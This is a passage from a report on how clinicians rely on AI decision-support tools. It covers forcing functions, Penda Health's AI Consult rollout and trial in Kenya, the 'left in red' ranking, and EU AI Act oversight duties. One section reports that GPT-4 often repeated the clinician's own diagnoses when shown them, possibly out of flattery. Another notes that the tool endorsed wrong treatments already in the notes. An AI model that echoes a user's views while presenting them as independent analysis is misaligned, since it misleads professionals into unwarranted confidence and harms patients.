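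Expressions of doubt have the same weakness as confidence scores. They help only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. A doctor learns nothing from doubt that appears in every answer, and she may reject good advice if it appears at random.

Some models also show the steps they took to reach an answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked several versions of AI on their reasoning and their final advice. In 58% of the cases where physicians preferred one model's reasoning, they were also most willing to rely on its advice. When they rejected a model's reasoning as circular or invented, they ranked its advice lower in 49 of 50 cases. But convincing reasoning was an imperfect guide to whether an answer was right, since physicians still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones.

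### Asking for the professional's own judgement first

Designers can change the order of work as well as the information on the screen. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. An AI tool might withhold its answer until a doctor has entered her own, or prompt her to explain why the AI could be wrong.

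Requiring people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong can work better than giving them an explanation of it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this requirement reduced over-reliance. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. If use of the tool is optional, a doctor who dislikes the extra steps may stop opening it.

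Forcing functions can also fail. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, with 373 participants, in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the dermatology study, all the physicians committed to an answer first, but they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one.

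A doctor who records an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and the deployer gets the record it needs to measure reliance. It may be best to require this step only for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

### A system that compares its reasoning with the doctor's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a more collaborative design in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, set its conclusions beside the doctor's, point out where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it. Seventy US clinicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others saw it afterwards.

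| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before they saw the AI | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI | 82% |
| AI answers first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements improved on the usual reference materials. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, doctors gained little from ordinary GPT-4. The structured comparison may explain the better result, but the two trials involved different doctors at different times. Some of the gain from 75% to 82% may again come from clinicians reconsidering their answers, because the same clinicians produced both figures on the same cases.

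The three-point difference between the two arrangements could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This doesn't make answering first a bad idea, because GPT-4 did well on these cases and the researchers planted no errors, so clinicians mostly gained by following it. A deployer would need a test that includes wrong advice to learn which order is safer.

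Among clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it but fell in 12.

### When a model repeats the doctor's opinion

The trial also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. Clinicians who answered first gave the AI their own views along with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis often repeated them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where the AI answered first, this happened 3% of the time.

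This behavior may be flattery, or the model may have used the clinician's list as evidence about the patient. Either way, the clinician can't treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. Of the clinicians who answered first, 97% said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, but they had no good reason to be more confident when the AI had only repeated their views.

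A deployer can avoid this and still have the doctor judge the case first. The software could send the case to the model without the doctor's answer, hide the result until she has entered her own, and then compare the two. The sample was small and the researchers looked for the pattern only after the trial, so the figures may differ elsewhere. But the change takes little effort and would be sensible even if the problem were less common.

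### What AI literacy training achieves

Deployers often use training to prevent over-reliance. According to its registry entry, the 2026 trial in Pakistan accepted only physicians with at least 10 hours of training on language models, including hands-on practice.

This trial, like the first, had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. But warning cues raised the scores of physicians who had already been trained, so the training left room for improvement. Hospitals should therefore not treat training as a substitute for a better interface.

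Doctors may not learn a tool's weaknesses just by using it, either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Similarly, the students who classified tissue samples could estimate how often the AI was wrong and still follow its mistakes.

Training might help more if professionals practised on past cases with known outcomes. A radiologist could judge 50 scans with the tool's advice, then see which of its errors she had accepted and which correct answers she had rejected. If she had accepted most of the tool's errors on scans with old injuries, she would know to look more carefully at those scans. She is unlikely to learn this from a general course on the limits of AI, because which errors she misses depends on the particular tool and her own habits.

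No trial has yet shown that such practice works. To test it, a hospital could give the exercise to a random half of its radiologists and an ordinary course to the rest, then compare how often each group relies too much or too little on the tool when reading new scans several months later. The hospital would have to repeat the exercise after a major update to the tool, since the new version might make different mistakes.

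## A full rollout: AI Consult in Kenyan primary care clinics

Penda Health has tested many of these design choices on real patients. Its 16 clinics in and around Nairobi are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers provide most of the care. They study for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

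### Advice at the press of a button

Penda launched the first version of its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians could press a button in the medical record to send their notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and receive comments on the visit. They could ask for a full analysis, a short summary or a treatment plan, and they chose the summary most often.

Korom and colleagues report that the button was used in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) uses system logs to show that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months and averaged 21.7%. Seven of the 16 clinics passed 60% in September 2024, so Korom and colleagues' figure may describe the clinics that used the button most, or a later month.

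Clinicians often didn't press the button when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that overconfidence will limit the use of a tool that waits for a request, because clinicians do not ask for help they think they don't need. Slow internet was also an obstacle at times, and the tool sometimes recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

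Clinicians often changed nothing after pressing the button for the full analysis. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested this analysis. The clinicians' initial notes raised a safety concern in 37% of the visits, yet in 62% of all 1,469 visits the clinician made no change in response to the tool. The reviewers considered 115 of the tool's responses potentially harmful, whereas Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases had found none unsafe.

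Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two figures are hard to compare, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice. A later check of the 37 most serious cases found that the tool had mostly failed to object to a problem, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician who kept her own plan could therefore count as following harmful advice, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan.

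### When to check and when to interrupt

The second version checks every visit without waiting for a request. Penda first planned to run the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In tests, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda therefore set the check to run whenever a clinician finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moved on.

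This caused a new problem when a red alert about an earlier section popped up while a clinician was typing her notes. Closing the alert counted as leaving the notes, so the software checked the half-written notes and could raise another red alert. Engineers changed the trigger so that closing an alert no longer started a check.

Penda set the thresholds by giving GPT-4o written instructions and examples of red, yellow and green responses. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. These alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians normally write, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

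Early designs showed only the red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell for moderate problems. It also added the green tick, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

Clinicians' feedback after the launch led to more changes. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool was raising alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda also adjusted the tool's instructions so that it would not ask for tests the clinics didn't have.

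Staff who watched clinicians at work found that responses were arriving too late to be useful because many clinicians were now using the software at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer, because better advice would be of little use if it arrived after the clinician had acted.

### The "left in red" rate

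A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can change her decision or leave it. If she changes it, the software checks again, and the alert may turn yellow or green. Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final response in at least one category was still red. Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients and gets a red alert in 45 visits. If she resolves every red alert in 25 of those visits, the other 20 are left in red and her rate is 20%.

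Some red alerts would disappear even if nobody saw them, because clinicians add to their notes as a visit goes on. To allow for this, Penda also ran the software on the notes of clinicians who did not have the tool, and recorded the colours without displaying them. If 45% of these clinicians' visits had a red response at some point and 40% ended with one, only the fall from 40% to 20% would be evidence that seeing the alerts made a difference.

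The measure is useful only if red visits are worse than others. Korom and colleagues compared the final colours with physicians' ratings of the same visits.

| Final response for that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours give some indication of errors in diagnosis and treatment, but errors in ordering tests did not clearly differ by colour. The physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red response on diagnosis, and they found a treatment error in a third of those that ended with a green response on treatment. A visit left in red is therefore worth reviewing, but the clinician was not necessarily wrong.

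### A weak first month, then coaching and rankings

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the background version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. These clinicians received training, but Penda did little else to encourage them for the first month. They left almost as many visits in red as the clinicians who could not see the alerts, with a rate of 35% to 40% in both groups at the start.

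A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or disagreed with them. In the early weeks, some red alerts did not appear reliably. One infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software recorded red alerts that the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues considered both deaths potentially preventable.

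Penda's managers thought the red alerts were generally good and worried that clinicians were ignoring them. On 1 March they began what Penda calls active deployment. At each clinic, high-performing colleagues acted as "peer champions", explaining how they had learned to use the tool well and giving others suggestions and feedback. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Coaches also encouraged clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines.

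Penda also sent clinicians their own "left in red" rates and showed them which decile they fell into among their colleagues. Many were surprised by their ranking. Leaders publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well, and coaches contacted individuals about their results.

The "left in red" rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others. For clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some common mistakes.

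Clinicians' responses varied. At the start, even those with some of the lowest rates (at the tenth percentile) left 20% of visits in red, but by the end they left none. Among clinicians with the highest rates, the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had lost interest. A rate of zero isn't necessarily ideal, though, since it means acting on every red alert, including any that are wrong.

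### Fewer errors in the records

To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the relative reductions in errors among clinicians with the tool, with the plausible range in brackets.

| | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
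| Treatment errors | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. These rates are high partly because the standard was demanding. For example, omitting follow-up instructions could count against a treatment plan. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

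The results improved after active deployment began, but the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. Engineers had also fixed the slow responses during the first month, and the peer champions, coaching and rankings were introduced at the same time. The study therefore can't show how much each of these changes helped, or whether the rankings were necessary.

The physicians also judged visits only from the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end, versus 490 in the other group. If a clinician had always given patients follow-up advice but only now wrote it down, her care would look better without having changed. Better note-taking can't easily explain the whole result, because the physicians also found fewer wrong medicines.

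OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of its employees were co-authors. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, which reduces the risk of bias, but an independent test was still needed.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached only about 40% of patients. Patients' views may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received medicines that the physicians considered inappropriate were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere.

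### A trial that measured treatment failure

The next test began in the same network in April 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the background version and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

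Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided which cases were treatment failures. These included patients who returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). That range runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the effect could be anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

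### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in different directions

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. Without any adjustment, the odds ratio is:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

The figure likely changed from 1.08 to 0.77 because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The trial randomly assigned clinicians rather than patients, so most of a clinic's patients could end up in one group by chance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively.

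An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A has sicker patients, and most of them see clinicians who have the tool.

| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

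Fewer treatments fail with AI in each clinic (the odds ratio is about 0.75 in both). But more fail with AI overall, because most of the AI group's patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Confirming that this happened in the trial would require each clinic's failure rate. Differences between individual clinicians may also have contributed.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it mainly compares patients at the same clinic, but it relies on fewer than 200 treatment failures across 16 clinics and 103 clinicians. The results favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The AI group also lost 61 patients to follow-up, compared with 29 in the other group, and a few unrecorded failures among them could change the result.

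Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw number of patients with a bad outcome was slightly higher in the AI group, but a reader could easily take this description to mean it was lower. At most, the trial supports a modest benefit. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on clinicians' notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, and Penda's existing audits and feedback may have left less room for improvement.

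Earlier use of the tool may also have hidden some of its effect. Penda had only slightly more than 100 clinical officers, so many in the trial had probably taken part in the rollout that ended four days before the trial began. If some who had used the tool were in the comparison group, they would have kept what they had learned from it.

The trial did confirm that the tool improved the written record. In a review of 2,000 visits, the panel rated clinicians with AI higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. Antibiotic costs were about 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost four cents.

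### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. For each one, it rated the advice, recorded whether the clinician followed it, and judged whether the response was justified. The counts below come from the trial's published flow diagram.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
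| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| All alerts (1,000) | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) |
| Responses judged justified (284) | 180 | 86 | 18 |

About 92% of the advice was safe and appropriate, but the panel considered only 28.4% of clinicians' responses justified. Clinicians were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, as they rejected 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate advice but only 22% of the safe advice. However, they followed 25 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts at least in part.

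The panel considered only 18 of the 232 refusals justified, which is strong evidence that clinicians could have helped more patients by following the tool's advice more often. Defending the right to refuse an AI's advice means accepting that people will sometimes refuse good advice.

Despite the low overall figure, clinicians ignored the tool in fewer than seven visits out of ten, because they sometimes followed part of its advice. They did so in 487 of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified. A single alert can contain several suggestions. In an example that OpenAI published, the tool flagged that a patient was anaemic and suggested revising the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering iron tests and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. A clinician who treated the anaemia but ordered no iron tests would have followed only part of this advice.

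The panel's verdicts on clinicians also closely matched its ratings of the advice. Clinicians fully followed 180 pieces of safe advice, and the panel considered fully following the advice justified in 180 cases. The panel may have judged clinicians mainly by whether the advice was good. If a patient had refused a test or couldn't pay for it, and the clinician didn't write this down, a reasonable decision not to follow the advice could look careless.

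### Whether clinicians were free to refuse

Clinicians can't avoid seeing a red alert in the background version, so the question is whether they could reject its advice without penalty.

There is a good case that clinicians could freely decline the tool's advice. The tool cannot prescribe or order anything, and clinicians always made the final decision. Korom and colleagues describe recognition and coaching but no fines or dismissals. Even after the rankings began, clinicians with the tool left about a fifth of visits in red. In the trial, clinical officers had to give written consent before taking part, and the researchers added no further incentives or enforcement. Clinicians still followed 77% of the reviewed red alerts at least partly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the trial as evidence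 that AI need not undermine clinicians' autonomy.

Advice can also be effective when clinicians are free to ignore it. Njeri told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She could have ignored the alert without affecting her "left in red" rate.

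The rankings are the first reason to doubt that clinicians' choice was voluntary. A clinician who rejected a red alert during the 2025 rollout knew that her rate would rise, that Penda's leaders could see it and that a coach might contact her. The study doesn't report that the rate affected pay or promotion, but a clinician might reasonably fear that it would. Penda's ranking also rewarded clinicians for changing their decisions about patients, whereas employees can meet a company's quota for AI use by asking pointless questions that change no decisions.

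It also counted correct decisions to reject the AI's advice as failures. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. If she correctly kept the injection, the visit stayed red and her ranking could fall. She could improve her ranking by prescribing tablets that would not work, or by rewording her notes until the alert went away.

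The rollout is therefore best described as compulsory consultation with social pressure to comply. The clinicians were freer than employees who face fines for using AI too little, but less free than the phrase "final decision" suggests. How free they were during the trial depends partly on whether the coaching and rankings continued, which a promise of no additional incentives would not rule out.

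Good results wouldn't make this use voluntary, but pressure isn't always wrong. A clinic may reasonably require clinicians to read a warning about low oxygen, because patients have an interest in their doing so. The case for ranking clinicians on whether they obey the warning is weaker, especially because Penda never tested coaching without the ranking. Penda could test this by giving all clinicians the same coaching, showing only a random half their rank, and comparing how often each group followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

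### A measure that credits good refusals

Penda could keep the "left in red" rate to find cases worth reviewing, but stop using it to rank clinicians. Physicians would review a random sample of red alerts, including ones the clinician acted on, without knowing who the clinician was. They would then count how often clinicians refused sound advice without good reason and how often they followed unsound advice.

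Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 red alerts, each in a separate visit, and 92 of each clinician's alerts contain sound advice. Clinician A acts on all 100. Clinician B rejects the eight unsound alerts and, by mistake, two sound ones.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red | 0 | 10 |
| Sound advice refused without good reason | 0 | 2 |
| Unsound advice followed | 8 | 0 |

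Penda's ranking would put A first, even though A made eight mistakes and B made two. Counting only unjustified refusals would still give A a perfect score, so the measure should include both counts.

Reviewers also need to know why a clinician refused the advice. The software could offer a short list of reasons, such as "patient declined", "test unavailable" or "not right for this patient", with space for a note. A reviewer could then recognize that advice was sound in general but wrong for a patient who could not swallow tablets. The software should also sometimes prompt clinicians to explain why they accepted advice.

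These counts would work better for a clinic than for an individual clinician. In the trial, 42 of the 1,000 reviewed alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, so Penda would have to review about 240 of a clinician's alerts to find ten like these. It could publish the totals for each clinic and privately show each clinician her own reviewed cases, including those in which she was right to reject the advice.

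## What law and professional rules require of deployers

Penda decided for itself how freely its clinicians could reject a red alert. The European Union's AI Act will set some minimum conditions for tools like Penda's, but most of the duties that matter to professionals did not yet apply in December 2026.

### Which EU duties apply now

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as criminal justice, asylum or hiring (Annex III of the Act), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). A deployer cannot avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a professional. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

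The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them days before the deadline, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

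| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers (the companies that develop AI systems) and deployers | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14) | Providers | Starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Assign competent overseers and inform workers (Article 26) | Deployers | Starts on the same dates as Article 14 |

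The AI literacy duty covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Deployers originally had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the new text, they must take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The official text still places the duty on deployers as well as governments, although the law firm Cooley describes it as shifting towards governments.

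The duty depends on the setting and the people staff will use the system on. But a hospital could argue that a general course is enough, even if paediatricians never learn from it how often the X-ray software is wrong about children.

Many existing tools will remain outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, later units of the same model are exempt until the design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a mammography viewer in 2029 that was first sold in 2027 without taking on any high-risk duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if this exemption would otherwise cover them.

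### What human oversight will require

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Providers must also enable these people to stop the system, disregard or reverse its output, and decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

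*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they use an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, they must tell those people that the system is being used.

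In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias badly. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Yet the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. They think the training and support in Article 26 should be read as covering it too. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could dispute it.

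They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty with only a notice, such as a sentence in the manual saying that users may trust the system too much. This would take almost no effort, but in their view it would not be enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

The Act doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to override advice too often, while deployers and the people affected by the decisions bear the consequences. Those consequences can be real, since most of the alerts that clinicians rejected in the Kenyan trial contained sound advice.

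Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision seldom proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the time stamps on decisions. If an official approved 60 recommendations in 20 minutes, for example, an expert could testify that the official can't have read the files. But logs need only be kept for six months, and a missed cancer may take years to come to light.

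It may also be unclear what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring tool treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A recruiter who accepts this list may have relied too much on the tool, or she may reasonably think that a difference of one person does not prove unfairness.

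### What the Act leaves to employers

The power to override a system is narrower than a right to refuse it. A doctor could decide not to use a tool for a particular patient, but Article 14 does not let her decline it for all her patients. Articles 14 and 26 also do not forbid her employer to give her a lower rating for overriding it. She may need "authority" to oversee the tool properly, but the Act doesn't define how much. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which presumably includes deciding how many patients she sees.

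Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but will not need anyone's consent. The duty to inform may not cover every professional, because it concerns workers who will be "subject to the use" of a system. That phrase describes an employee evaluated by software more clearly than it describes a radiologist who uses software to evaluate patients.

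Other laws can give staff more influence. *Recital 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that the Act leaves in place existing duties to inform and consult workers. An employer with a duty to consult has to hear objections but can usually go ahead anyway. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), countries and collective agreements may also set rules more favourable to workers.

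According to the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations*, people seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer what role a high-risk AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. This right could indirectly help professionals, because a deployer that expects such questions has a reason to let its staff record why they accepted or rejected the system's output. The right will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply.

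EU data protection law gives deployers a reason to take overrides seriously. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agency whose caseworkers approve almost every score may therefore find it hard to argue that people make its decisions. The rule protects people who apply for loans or benefits, but not caseworkers whose managers dislike their overrides.

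### Rules for lawyers, doctors and judges

Professional rules apply to the individual as well as the employer, so a lawyer cannot excuse a false citation by saying her firm told her to use AI. In the United States, the main guidance for lawyers on using AI is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

The opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts. This comes closer to informed use than the EU's literacy duty, because it concerns the tool the lawyer actually uses. Managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained.

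The opinion says that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Stricter guidance in England and Wales tells judges not to enter any information into a public chatbot unless it is already public.

How much a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. She might skim a summary she wants only for background, but she must verify every case she cites to a court. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, recommended that doctors be prepared to explain why they followed AI advice and document their reasons when they depart from it.

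Disclosure rules differ more. Under the bar association's opinion, a lawyer must tell a client about AI use if the client asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose this to patients. Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to disclose the research behind a judgment, though they are personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

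None of this guidance gives professionals a general right to refuse AI, and competence rules could eventually require them to use it. The bar association wrote in its opinion that lawyers might conceivably have to use AI one day to do certain tasks competently. A lawyer who then declined to use it for those tasks might be breaking a professional rule, even if her firm had left the choice to her.

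### Laws and contracts that give staff a say

Germany gives employees an unusually strong say over workplace technology. A works council, which employees elect to represent them, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the council and employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been entitled to an outside expert.

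This power depends on whether the employer can monitor staff through the tool, not on the quality of the tool's advice. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did. A hospital would probably need the council's agreement to use a tool that logs each doctor's overrides, and the council could insist that managers never see individual override rates.

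Some American unions have bargained over AI. Nurses at several large private hospitals in New York City ended a strike in February 2026 with contracts that, according to their union, included safeguards on AI. The clearest right to refuse is in the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios, which ran until May 2026 and barred companies from requiring screenwriters to use AI software. Screenwriters don't make decisions about patients or defendants, and a hospital would have a stronger case than a studio for requiring a tool that prevents deaths. But it could agree to a similar rule for tools that mainly save time.

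State laws can also reserve a decision for a professional. Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review treatment requests, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. The law would do little to help a physician whose employer expected her to confirm the software's answer in two minutes.

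### Overriding under a daily target

A right to override is useful only if the professional has time to exercise it. Suppose a caseworker has 360 minutes a day for decisions. Accepting the AI's recommendation takes her 8 minutes per file. Overriding it takes 20, because she has to look for more evidence and write down her reasons. The number of overrides she has time for is:

overrides possible = (minutes available − files × minutes to accept) / (minutes to override − minutes to accept)

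| Files she must finish each day | Overrides she has time for |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 3 |
| 45 | 0 |

If the AI is wrong in 10% of files, she has time to correct all its errors when her target is 30 files, but not when it is 40. At 45 she can't correct any without missing her target or working late, although her legal authority hasn't changed. In practice she would need even more time, because she has to check many sound recommendations to find the wrong ones.

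But how hard a tool is to override is only one influence on whether professionals follow it. Allegheny's screeners often rejected reports with the mandatory label, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval.

An employer that wants staff to be able to use their right to override the AI could base targets on how long careful decisions take, allowing for a realistic number of overrides, and lower them when a new tool produces many errors. It could also promise, in the employment contract or a collective agreement, that nobody will be penalized for an override made in good faith, even if the AI turns out to have been right. The promise should cover indirect penalties too, because a caseworker who overrides the AI six times a day may lose her bonus for finishing fewer files.
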